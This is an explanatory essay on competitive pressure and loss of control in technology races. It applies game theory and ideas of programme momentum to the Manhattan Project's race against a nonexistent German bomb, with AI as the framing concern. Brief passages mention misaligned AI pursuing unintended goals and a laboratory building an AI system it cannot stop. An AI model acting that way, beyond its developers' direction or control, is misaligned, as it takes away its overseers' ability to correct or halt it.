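# Competitive pressure and loss of control in technology races, from the Manhattan Project to AI

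## What a technology race is and how control over one can be lost

A technology race is a competition in which each party, whether a state or a company, speeds up its work on a technology because it fears that another will have it first. A race between states for military power is usually called an arms race, a term that also covers build-ups of existing weapons. The atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile all came out of such races, and scholars now apply the same ideas to artificial intelligence (AI), which companies and governments are competing to develop. Competitors may lose the ability to slow down, even when most of them would prefer to.

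The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, shows the problem in a simple form. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944 it was evident that Germany had abandoned its own project, but work continued at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapon. The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat recalled in *Rotblat Account* that "the whole purpose" of his being there had gone, and he asked to leave. *Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary of him in the journal Science, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds at that point. Rotblat asked why colleagues whose main motive had been Germany did not quit "when this factor ceased to be".

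The Manhattan Project did not slow down when its original rival dropped out, so by then something else was driving it, whether a new rival, a new use for the weapon or the programme itself.

### Control over the pace and control over the technology

"Loss of control" can mean two things here. Participants lose control over the pace when none of them can slow development, even if most want to. The people who built or own a system lose control over the technology when they can no longer direct or stop it. An atomic bomb, accidents aside, goes off when its owner decides, so its makers could lose control of the pace while keeping full control of the weapon. Conversely, a single laboratory with no competitors and no deadline could build an AI system that it can't stop.

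Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, make a similar distinction. They treat misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, as one cause of harm. They group race dynamics and coordination failures separately as "risk amplifiers", which make every kind of harm more likely and more severe. They argue that a race presses developers to release systems before testing them properly. Losing control of the pace can thus lead to losing control of the technology, but the remedies differ. An agreement to slow down allows more time for safety work but does not by itself make any system easier to direct.

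The word "can" in the first definition could be misread. Any participant can shut down its own programme, but doing so may not slow the technology as a whole, because the others carry on. Whether it would depends on how rivals would respond, and two simple games from game theory show how much their response matters.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Take two rivals, A and B, each of which must either hold back or race. The numbers below rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's number first. In a prisoner's dilemma they look like this:

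| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2, though each would have got 3 if both had held back. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* gives arms races as a standard example of this kind of game. It defines an equilibrium as an outcome in which each side is making its best response to the other, so neither gains by changing course alone. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium in this table.

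The stag hunt comes from a story in Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) applied the story to arms policy in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. In his version, each state likes mutual disarmament best, then being armed while others are not, then an arms competition, and finally being disarmed while its neighbours are armed.

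| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that each side now prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. This creates a second equilibrium, in which both hold back, but mutual racing remains an equilibrium too, and the players can still end up there. Jervis points out that a hunter may suspect that another has misunderstood the situation, or that a third is unreliable. If he voices the suspicion, the others become more likely to desert, which makes it more rational for him to desert as well.

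Treating the rankings as quantities shows how the two games differ in practice. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. In the stag hunt, holding back is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p to A on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, so holding back is the better choice when p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 1 + 2p for holding back and 2 + 2p for racing, so racing is worth one point more whatever A believes about B.

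In a stag hunt, assurance is therefore enough to prevent a race. Each side has reason to keep holding back if it can see that the other is doing the same, so the main requirement is verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, even perfect verification does not prevent a race by itself, because a party that knows its rival is holding back still does best by racing. The payoffs have to change, and a penalty of two points for racing would be enough. Racing would then be worth 2 against a rival that holds back and 0 against one that races, while holding back would still be worth 3 and 1, respectively.

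The incentive to race is weaker when the game repeats. Suppose the same two parties play the prisoner's dilemma every year, and each holds back until the other races, then races in every later year. Cheating earns one extra point now and loses one point in every later year, so with these payoffs restraint pays if the chance of another round is above one half. Jervis therefore treats the indefinitely repeated game much like a stag hunt. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) stresses that the parties must also be able to tell cooperation from cheating. A technology that could give lasting dominance to whoever gets it first undermines this argument for restraint, because the winner may not have to face another round.

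It is often hard to tell which game a real race resembles, partly because the participants do not write down the comparison that would settle it. Jervis reprints a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if Britain alone built a line to Seistan, if Russia alone did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He left out the case in which neither built, which is the one outcome whose ranking distinguishes a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma.

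### The security dilemma

Both games assume that the parties know what counts as racing. Between states this is often unclear, because the same step can be defensive in purpose and threatening in effect. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, and the other responds. Jervis contrasts this with safety at home, where bars on the windows alarm only burglars. Britain before 1914 needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever the British intended. Jervis thinks the British were right to see the new German fleet as a weapon aimed at them, so a race can involve a real threat as well as a security dilemma.

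In Jervis's account, the severity of the dilemma depends most on the fear of being exploited, of holding back while the other side does not. If the payoff for holding back alone in the stag hunt table falls from 1 to −5, A must be more than seven-eighths sure that B will hold back before restraint makes sense, even though A still likes mutual restraint best. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see what the other does. In a technology race, much of that margin of safety is the lead, the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. But a state's leaders act on their own sense of its vulnerability, which may be far from accurate.

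### Programme momentum

None of this explains why a programme would continue without its rival. Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology who studied the growth of electric power networks, argued that large technical systems gain momentum as they expand. *Momentum*, an undated essay on his theory, explains that early decisions shape an organisation's culture, the culture excludes alternatives, and changing direction becomes harder. Programme momentum is the same tendency in a research and construction programme, which may continue because of its money, staff, schedules and institutions after its original reason has weakened.

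Langdon Winner, a political theorist, took the idea further in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He argued that when a large technical organisation has achieved its goal, it goes back to the politicians with a new "mission" instead of closing down. His example was NASA, which made many proposals after the Moon landings, all on the grounds that the aerospace "team" must not break up. Defence establishments on two continents can also each justify their growth by pointing to the other, an arrangement he called "the perfect circle". From outside, this looks just like a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides build and cite the other as the reason. Winner gave examples but did not test the idea, and he did not claim that the pattern is universal.

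Technological momentum is also weaker than the metaphor suggests. In an interview from the 1980s, American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes spoke of technology's "tremendous momentum" and the burden of living with systems built for other purposes. He also thought technology quite tamable, and his research described small-town councils in Victorian England that held up electrification for years. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, extend his scheme to mature systems, which can meet opposition and shrink. The military historian Alex Roland (2020), in *Is military technology deterministic?*, concludes that nothing in human behaviour is deterministic. Still, a mistaken belief in unstoppable technology can have some of the same effects as the real thing, because leaders who are sure that nobody can slow a race have little reason to try.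 Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen on this point: "the fact that influential people believe that it does has real consequences".

### Collingridge's dilemma of control

Even a party with no rival and no entrenched programme faces a problem of timing, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, change has become slow and expensive. In his example, the car's design was still easy to change in 1908, but nobody could have foreseen then how it would pollute city air.

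Technologies become hard to control once they are established, partly because of momentum, but Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, show that Collingridge also blamed competition between firms, states or blocs of states. Competitors converge on one version of a technology and work on improving it, so fewer alternatives survive and fewer influential people are inclined to question the direction. Long lead times, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure make mistakes even more expensive to correct.

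Another of his observations, about energy planning, applies closely to races. Planners who expected demand to grow counted only undersupply as an error. They built generously, consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, and the resulting demand seemed to prove the forecast right. He called this the hedging circle. A government that counts falling behind as the only error in a race will reason the same way, and its rival's reaction will seem to prove it right.

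Collingridge advised keeping several options open and preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. Genus and Stirling note that he said much less about who should take part in such decisions, or how people without power could influence them. Competition raises a more immediate difficulty, because a party that pauses to learn more in the early period, when changing course is easiest, may lose its lead.

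### Three explanations of a race

People tend to explain past and current technology races in one of three ways. On one account, competition leaves leaders no choice but to race. Leaders on each side would accept mutual restraint if they could rely on it, but they cannot. Evidence for this would include serious offers of restraint that failed because of a lack of trust or verification, and programmes that slowed once the rival's had visibly slowed.

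Others hold that domestic institutions drive the programme. Laboratories, armed services and firms want the work to continue, and they cite the foreign threat to get it funded. Evidence for this account would include programmes that continue after the rival is gone and alarming estimates of the rival that later prove wrong. This account can be combined with the previous one, since Jervis himself observed that cooperation is especially hard where a military-industrial complex makes arms valuable in themselves.

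The remaining possibility is that the race is a sound response to a real threat. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is not foolish, because a party that holds back alone gets the worst result. Advocates of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb made this argument, warning that if the Soviet Union had the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Their opponents believed the American margin was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Settling such a dispute required facts about the rival that decision-makers seldom knew, such as how far it had got and what it would have done with a lead. Leaders can therefore reasonably decide to race on a premise that turns out to be false. Their actions after they learn it was false are better evidence of what is driving the programme than the original decision.

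## The race against a German bomb, 1939–1944

The fear of a German bomb, which drew Rotblat and many of his colleagues to Los Alamos, began with an experiment in Berlin. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium nuclei split into two roughly equal pieces when bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch calculated that each split released a great deal of energy, and Frisch named the process fission.

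If a splitting nucleus also released neutrons, those neutrons could split other nuclei and release more neutrons, causing a chain reaction. With each fission causing two more, 80 doublings would split about a kilogram of uranium in a small fraction of a second. The reaction could be controlled to supply power or left uncontrolled to make a bomb. In early 1939 nobody yet knew how many neutrons a fission released, or whether ordinary uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Uranium-235, the isotope that fissions most readily, makes up only 1 in 140 parts of the natural metal and is extremely hard to separate from the rest, according to *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's official history (Gosling, 2010).

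### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a chain reaction in 1933, shortly after fleeing from the Nazis to England. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. He expected many people to think this premature until it was too late. This problem is close to the dilemma Collingridge described 45 years later.

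After the discovery of fission, Szilard took his proposal to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi answered "Nuts!" and put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10 per cent is not remote if it is the chance of dying. Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

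Weart's *Scientists with a secret* uses the participants' papers and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, later Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was the only other one running a similar experiment. He warned of bombs in the hands of "certain governments" and said that he might send a cable if the Americans agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work but did not mention secrecy. When no cable came, the French concluded that the Americans had dropped the idea, and in March published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

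The Columbia group had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the journal Physical Review on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the editor to hold them back. Fermi disliked this but accepted the majority's wish. At the end of the month Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would submit papers as usual, so that each had a dated claim to the discovery, but journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate privately among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to cooperate, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts. Joliot's final reply was "my opinion is to publish now".

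Joliot's group had several reasons to publish. Joliot believed in open science, and like Bohr and Fermi, the French thought a bomb was many years off, if it was possible at all. They did not expect everyone to keep to an unprecedented secrecy pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the French might lose the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They had also read an American press release that wrongly said the Washington group had already announced their result. And they doubted that papers passed around four countries would stay out of Germany.

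Much of this is the hunter's reasoning in Jervis's stag hunt, since the French might have withheld their results if they had been confident that everyone else would. Szilard's letter and Fermi's, which arrived two days apart, gave them little reason for confidence. Szilard argued that the Americans should stay silent anyway, because they would then know Joliot's results while he would not know theirs, and he would have to agree to secrecy. But the Columbia department gave up and published.

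The French then published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that publication set off official research in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union, and that Szilard had come "within an inch of success". He may overstate how close Szilard came, because German scientists already knew about fission and could have measured the neutrons themselves before long.

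A second attempt at secrecy worked. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a suitable moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but the head of his department sided with Szilard. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption themselves, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, a rare substance they never had enough of. In the summer of 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded American journal editors to send fission papers to his committee before printing them, and within weeks he controlled publication across the field.

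Secrecy was easier to arrange in 1940. British, French and German scientists had stopped publishing when war broke out, so an American who kept quiet was less likely to lose a discovery to a foreign rival, and a handful of editors could enforce the rule. Breit's scheme was also narrower than an agreement to hold back. It restricted what Germany could learn without slowing American research, so it protected a lead. But once secrecy was normal everywhere, the Allies could infer little from German physicists' silence.

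### From Einstein's letter to full production

Szilard had meanwhile turned to governments, drafting a letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) called a new type of bomb "conceivable" and offered two pieces of evidence about Germany. The Germans had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines they had seized, and the son of a senior German official, von Weizsäcker, was attached to the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin, where scientists were repeating some of the American work. Both facts were consistent with a bomb project, but also with ordinary research on a promising source of power. Einstein asked only for an official contact for the physicists, attention to uranium supplies and help in finding money for university experiments. Roosevelt set up a committee, which spent its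 first $6,000 in February 1940.

A month later in Britain, Frisch and another refugee physicist, Rudolf Peierls, calculated that about a pound of pure uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940), they wrote that they had no information that anyone else had had the idea, and thought it quite possible that nobody in Germany had. But the theory was in print, so they considered a German project "quite conceivable". They argued that no shelter would protect against such a weapon, and that the best reply was to threaten to use one in return. Since making the uranium would take at least several months, it would be too late to start once Germany was known to have a bomb.

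On this reasoning, Britain should begin without evidence of a German project, because waiting for it might be fatal. The reasoning also depended on technical guesses that made a German bomb look easier than it was. A pound of uranium-235 was far too little for a bomb, and the pair believed a separation plant could be small enough to escape notice. They did suggest what to look for: activity at the Czech mines, German purchases of uranium abroad, and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, the Munich professor who had invented what they considered the best separation method.

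Their memorandum led the British government to set up a committee code-named MAUD. In its July 1941 report, the committee (MAUD Committee, 1941) raised the required amount to about 25 pounds, priced a plant at £5 million and expected material for a first bomb by the end of 1943. Its only evidence about Germany was that the Germans had gone to great trouble to obtain heavy water, which the committee thought unlikely to be of immediate use in war. It added that its own approach would probably occur to "any capable physicist". The committee also gave a reason for building the bomb that did not depend on Germany. Even if the war ended first, the effort would not be wasted, since "no nation would care to risk being caught without" such a weapon.

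American reviewers had reached a similar position two months earlier with even less evidence. In the National Academy of Sciences' *Report of the Uranium Committee* of May 1941, they wrote that the country "must not risk giving an enemy nation the advantage". They expected no bomb before 1945, but they were thinking of a struggle that might last a decade or more. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science, wanted better proof that the work would produce results in time. The British findings supplied it, and in Gosling's account they were the turning point for the American effort. They also reminded officials that fission was a German discovery and that a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute had been working on uranium since the spring of 1940. James Conant, the president of Harvard and Bush's deputy, said "We must do it first" in remarks from September 1941 reproduced by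 the Nuclear Museum (2014).

In October Roosevelt told Bush to find out whether a bomb could be built, and at what cost, but not to start production. The next month the National Academy of Sciences (1941) reported that an all-out effort might produce bombs in significant numbers within three or four years. The report's main text mentions Germany only as a target, in the reviewers' estimate that one to ten tons of uranium-235 could devastate its military and industrial sites.

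Fear of the German programme was greatest in mid-1942, when the Americans were moving from research to production. In June Arthur Compton, who led the work at the University of Chicago, warned Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. He assumed that German physicists were as able as his own and had started earlier. Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine, but it was also useful to Compton, who wanted his programme to go faster.

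Compton estimated German progress from American progress, so each sign that a bomb was feasible made a German bomb seem nearer, and the fear of one grew. A programme whose leaders judge a rival this way can speed up indefinitely even if the rival is doing nothing, because they treat their own successes as evidence of the threat.

By May 1942 Bush's advisers could not tell which of four ways of making bomb material would work best, and recommended pushing ahead with all of them. The army took over construction, and in September it put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge of the whole project. He dropped one method in November and took the other three to full-scale plants without the usual pilot stage. On 1 December he told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works. Fermi achieved the first self-sustaining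 chain reaction a day later, under the stands of a Chicago sports ground. Roosevelt gave final approval on 28 December.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, the project cost about $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, against an original estimate of about $148 million for the years to 1944. In its peak year it took 1 per cent of federal spending and 0.4 per cent of gross domestic product, the same share of the economy as the Moon programme at its height. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts the workforce at about 130,000 at its largest. Turnover was so high that roughly half a million people worked on the bomb before the war ended.

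### What Germany was doing

German officials considered the same step in 1942 and decided against it. Their physicists knew that a bomb was possible in principle, but they and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, expected it to take three or four years. The American reviewers had given the same estimate, but the Americans concluded from it that a bomb might decide the war, while the Germans concluded that it would come too late. Germany was also short of the labour and raw materials needed for the project. Wellerstein adds that the Germans thought it extremely unlikely that the Americans or anyone else would succeed, so they felt no pressure to race.

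Germany kept a research programme, mostly on reactors, but never turned it into a production effort. At the end of the war, Werner Heisenberg's team was still trying to complete an experimental heavy-water reactor at Haigerloch, in south-west Germany. Gosling judges that Germany was little nearer to a bomb in 1945 than in 1939.

### How the Allies found out

Groves did not appoint a group to gather intelligence on the German project until late 1943, about a year after Roosevelt had approved production. The British had better sources, including a spy inside a German scientific publishing house. By the end of 1943 they had concluded that the German programme was not making progress towards a bomb, because they could follow Heisenberg's movements too easily and saw no sign of the industrial plants a bomb would require.

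They passed this on to Groves's intelligence staff, but it did not change his policy. In January 1944 he replied that the evidence was "indirect and negative". Germany had enough raw material, according to repeated reports, and its scientists had shown an early interest. He wanted both facts "explained away" before he would disregard the danger. He had a point, since failing to find a project does not prove that none exists. But it is hard to say what evidence short of occupying Germany could have satisfied him.

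His civilian superior, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, was already changing his account. In February 1944 Stimson told a few members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". In June he told some of the same men that in the early part of the effort "we had been in a serious race with Germany". Employment on the project peaked that month.

Firmer evidence came from Alsos, a mission of scientists and intelligence officers that followed the invading armies. In November 1944 its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, examined papers at Strasbourg, where the younger von Weizsäcker, whom Einstein's letter had mentioned, had become a professor. These papers, along with other documents, laboratory inspections, interviews and tests of river water, led Goudsmit to conclude that the Germans had not built a bomb and were unlikely to build one soon. The mission reported this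 to Groves, who seems not to have been fully convinced until Allied forces had seized the remaining German material and scientists in the spring of 1945. Nobody announced the finding to the staff as a whole, but Los Alamos scientists seem to have understood this by the end of 1944, and Rotblat, who had heard it from a British colleague, left.

### Did a mistaken belief start the race?

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk at Cambridge, argued in 2022 that the scientists had made a tragic mistake. Because they believed they were in a desperate race with Hitler, they lobbied for a crash programme and then staffed it. Germany was not racing, so the programme deterred nothing and mainly brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner, by perhaps a decade. Without the scientists' advocacy, he thinks, the United States would not have made such an effort during the war and would have struggled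 to justify the expense afterwards. If the bomb had arrived in the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death, international control might have had a better chance. Belfield found the same pattern in the American fear of a "missile gap" in the late 1950s, and he warned people concerned about AI not to repeat it, advising them to make sure that there really is a race before joining one.

The estimate of a decade is a guess about a world without the wartime project, and it is probably too long. The MAUD Committee thought that no great power would willingly go without the weapon, and the American reviewers of May 1941 were already planning for a long struggle. Either argument would have mattered in Washington or Moscow after 1945, even without a German threat. But getting three unproven processes working in under three years took an exceptional wartime effort, and few peacetime governments would have paid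 for plants before the research was finished. A delay of several years seems likely, though nobody can say how many.

Fear of a German bomb was not unreasonable in 1941. German scientists had discovered fission, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. It had restricted uranium sales, sought heavy water and devoted much of a leading institute to fission research. Belfield himself says that the scientists were arguably right to act on what they knew, and Wellerstein considers the fears up to 1942 arguably justified. The stakes also favoured building a bomb as a precaution. If a German monopoly would be 20 times as bad as an unnecessary programme, and having a bomb would prevent that harm, then building one makes sense whenever the chance of a German bomb is above 5 per cent.

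That calculation depends on what one counts against an unnecessary programme. In 1941 officials counted the money and scarce scientists it would use. Belfield would add the danger of living with nuclear weapons sooner than necessary. If that made a German monopoly only four times as bad as a needless programme, the threshold would rise to 25 per cent. Even then, someone with the evidence of 1941 could reasonably have gone ahead.

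The Americans went wrong later, mostly by failing to look for evidence of German progress. Frisch and Peierls had listed signs of a German project to watch for in March 1940, and Compton's alarmed memorandum asked for more intelligence, yet the Americans committed themselves to production before they had a group to collect it. Their own work should also have changed their estimate of the German threat. By 1943 they knew that a bomb required enormous factories, which Frisch and Peierls had not foreseen and which Germany would have struggled to hide. Wellerstein remarks that, after a while, one had to imagine the Germans performing miracles to believe they could finish a bomb in time for the war.

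## Why the bomb project continued after the German threat ended, 1944–1945

Scientists at Los Alamos worked harder after the German threat had faded. American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Day After Trinity*, a documentary in which several of them look back, dates this change to soon after American intelligence learned in late 1944 that the German effort had failed. Robert Wilson, a physicist who ran one of the research divisions, remembered working weekends and almost every night until he nearly collapsed.

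### Rotblat's departure

Rotblat came to New Mexico in early 1944 to join the British team under James Chadwick. He had taken up bomb work reluctantly, reasoning that an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using a German one. That March, at dinner in the Chadwicks' house, he heard Groves remark that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviet Union was then an ally, and thousands of its people were dying every day on the Eastern Front. Rotblat felt the remark as a betrayal. His talks with Niels Bohr, who foresaw a nuclear arms race between East and West, made him more uneasy.

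The evidence for Groves's remark is Rotblat's memory. He published it in 1985, 41 years after the dinner, and allowed that he was giving the meaning and perhaps not the exact words. In that account Groves spoke of "the real purpose" of the bomb, but in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, the phrase is "one purpose". Lamperti (2012), in *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, quotes a third version, "the whole purpose", which Rotblat said he remembered to the word. The difference matters because "the whole purpose" would make the race with Germany a pretext, while "one purpose" would mean only that Groves was also thinking about the post-war world. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, finds the remark plausible but a little "too perfect". Groves's biographer Stan Norris, commenting on that article, noted that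 Groves visited Los Alamos twice that month, so the dinner could have happened.

Norris also pointed out that Rotblat stayed for another eight months. By Rotblat's account, he decided to leave in October, when Chadwick told him that the Germans were not working on a bomb. His biographer Andrew Brown thinks he was also pushed. Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists on the project who wanted to go home to Paris, where their old chief, Joliot-Curie, was a known Communist. Chadwick could make his own position easier by removing anyone who was not British, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. Rotblat, however, remembered that Chadwick was unhappy about his request to leave. *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025) calls the departure far more complicated than the "moralistic account" of 1985, "but no less noble". That seems fair. Rotblat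 had a moral reason to leave, and his superior may have found his departure convenient, which could help explain why he left when nobody else did.

Security officers at first suspected Rotblat of planning to parachute into Poland with the bomb's secrets. After he disproved this, they let him leave on condition that he told nobody why. He said instead that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

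### Why his colleagues stayed

Rotblat drew on earlier conversations and others held long afterwards to explain why scientists who had feared a German bomb stayed when he left. The most common reason was curiosity. They wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others wanted to postpone the debate until the war with Japan was over, because the bomb might save American lives by ending it. A few agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat considered all these people a minority, and thought most of the staff were content to let others decide how their work was used.

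Richard Feynman, then in his mid-twenties, had joined the project because he saw no reason why the Germans could not do what the Americans could. He did not reconsider when Germany was defeated. "I simply didn't think, okay?" he told the BBC in 1981 in *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, and he called this immoral. Six years earlier, in *Los Alamos From Below*, he had described how it happened: you start for a good reason, work very hard, enjoy the work and stop thinking. Frank Oppenheimer, a physicist and the younger brother of the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, recalled that "the machinery had caught us in its trap". Most of the fervour had been directed against Germany, he said, yet nobody slowed down when the war in Europe ended on 8 May 1945.

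Robert Wilson, a pacifist before the war, did stop to think about whether to continue. In early 1945 he put up notices for a meeting on "The Impact of the Gadget", using the laboratory's name for the bomb. In a 1982 interview (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*), he recalled that Robert Oppenheimer warned him of trouble with the security officers, then came to the meeting and dominated it. About 20 people attended and asked why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won.

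Oppenheimer answered that if the army kept the bomb secret, the delegates to the United Nations founding conference, due to open in San Francisco on 25 April, would design the peace without knowing that such a weapon was possible. The meeting agreed that the laboratory should build and demonstrate the bomb in time for the delegates to take it into account. Wilson later called this a "rationalization". The argument turned a reason to doubt the project into a reason to work faster, but the laboratory missed the deadline. The delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, three weeks before the first test, and Wilson does not describe anyone reopening the question in any of these recollections.

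His memories do not fit together well. In the documentary he says that between 30 and 50 people attended, that leaving "was not in the air", and that he knew of nobody who had suggested it. In an essay written 25 years after the test, which Lamperti quotes, he went further, writing that the defeat of Germany had not made him re-examine his part in the work and that, to his knowledge, none of his friends had raised the question. Yet by his own account he had called a meeting to discuss it. Perhaps the group settled the matter so firmly in the winter that by May they no longer felt they had a choice to make.

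Wilson later regretted not leaving. According to Brown, Rotblat had worked in Wilson's own group, but the condition the security officers imposed kept Wilson from learning about Rotblat's resignation, the only one made on principle.

Secrecy also limited what scientists at one site knew about discussions at another. Wilson travelled to the Chicago laboratory about once a month as a courier and heard talk there of demonstrating the bomb, but he never learned that the Chicago scientists had formally proposed a demonstration to the government. Norris believes that Groves tried to restrict the news about Germany to keep the scientists working.

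Some people worked harder once they knew what they were making, so ignorance alone does not explain why work continued. Feynman took over a group of young army recruits who fed punched cards through calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had solved three problems in nine months. After Robert Oppenheimer obtained permission for Feynman to tell them what the work was for, they solved nine in the next three months, working nights without supervision. Some of that ninefold gain came from better methods and a less distracted supervisor, but Feynman was sure that the explanation had transformed the recruits, because they now saw that they were fighting a war.

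### Why the leadership carried on

The men who directed the project had never tied it so closely to Germany. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, quotes the minutes of a 5 May 1943 meeting of the Military Policy Committee, the small group that supervised Groves. The members generally thought the best target for the first bomb would be a concentration of Japanese ships. They wanted deep water so that a bomb that failed to explode would be hard to salvage, and they thought the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn from one. The meeting took place months before British intelligence concluded that the German programme was making no real progress.

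Byers adds that several historians have searched the records and found no sign that anyone systematically considered using the bomb in Europe. Wellerstein, however, thinks Roosevelt might have used a bomb on Germany if he had had one in early 1945. Wellerstein writes that the project changed gradually from a deterrent against Germany into a weapon for first use against Japan. Bush told Roosevelt as early as June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind. Most scientists heard nothing of this. When Goudsmit of the Alsos mission remarked in early 1945 that the Americans would no longer need to use their bomb, an army major attached to the mission replied, "if we have such a weapon, we are going to use it".

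The German threat, which ended in 1944, had mainly been the scientists' reason for building the bomb. Their superiors already had another reason, and their plans extended beyond that one too. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, the president's home in New York State, and initialled a secret agreement on "tube alloys", the British code name for the bomb project. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) provided for the United States and Britain to keep developing atomic energy together, for military and commercial purposes, after the defeat of Japan.

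Money and reputations also mattered. On 27 March 1945 Groves recorded a conversation with the under-secretary of war, who had asked whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. Groves had heard of no one. He said that flinching would make a "complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of all who had authorised, urged or even permitted the work. They agreed that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element from the picture" but not the need to go ahead.

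Here Groves, the head of the programme, writing at the time, separates the race from the reasons for continuing and includes professional embarrassment among those reasons. James Byrnes, who ran war mobilisation and would soon be secretary of state, had raised a similar concern earlier that month. He warned Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion with no assurance of a result, and that failure would bring a relentless investigation. But Groves did not write down why going ahead was still necessary, and he may simply have been thinking of the war with Japan.

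The date of the Potsdam conference also put pressure on the laboratory. In early June Truman, who had become president when Roosevelt died in April, told Stimson that he had put off his meeting with Stalin and Churchill until mid-July to allow more time for the bomb. He wanted to know whether it worked before he met Stalin. The leaders then fixed a date for the conference, which opened at Potsdam, outside Berlin, on 17 July. Wilson recalled that components kept failing and many people felt they could not possibly be ready, but that there would be a test on 16 July "come hell or high water". Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the pressure to finish before Potsdam had been intense. Germany had surrendered two months earlier and nobody else was close to having a bomb, so the hurry in those weeks was not a response to a rival's progress.

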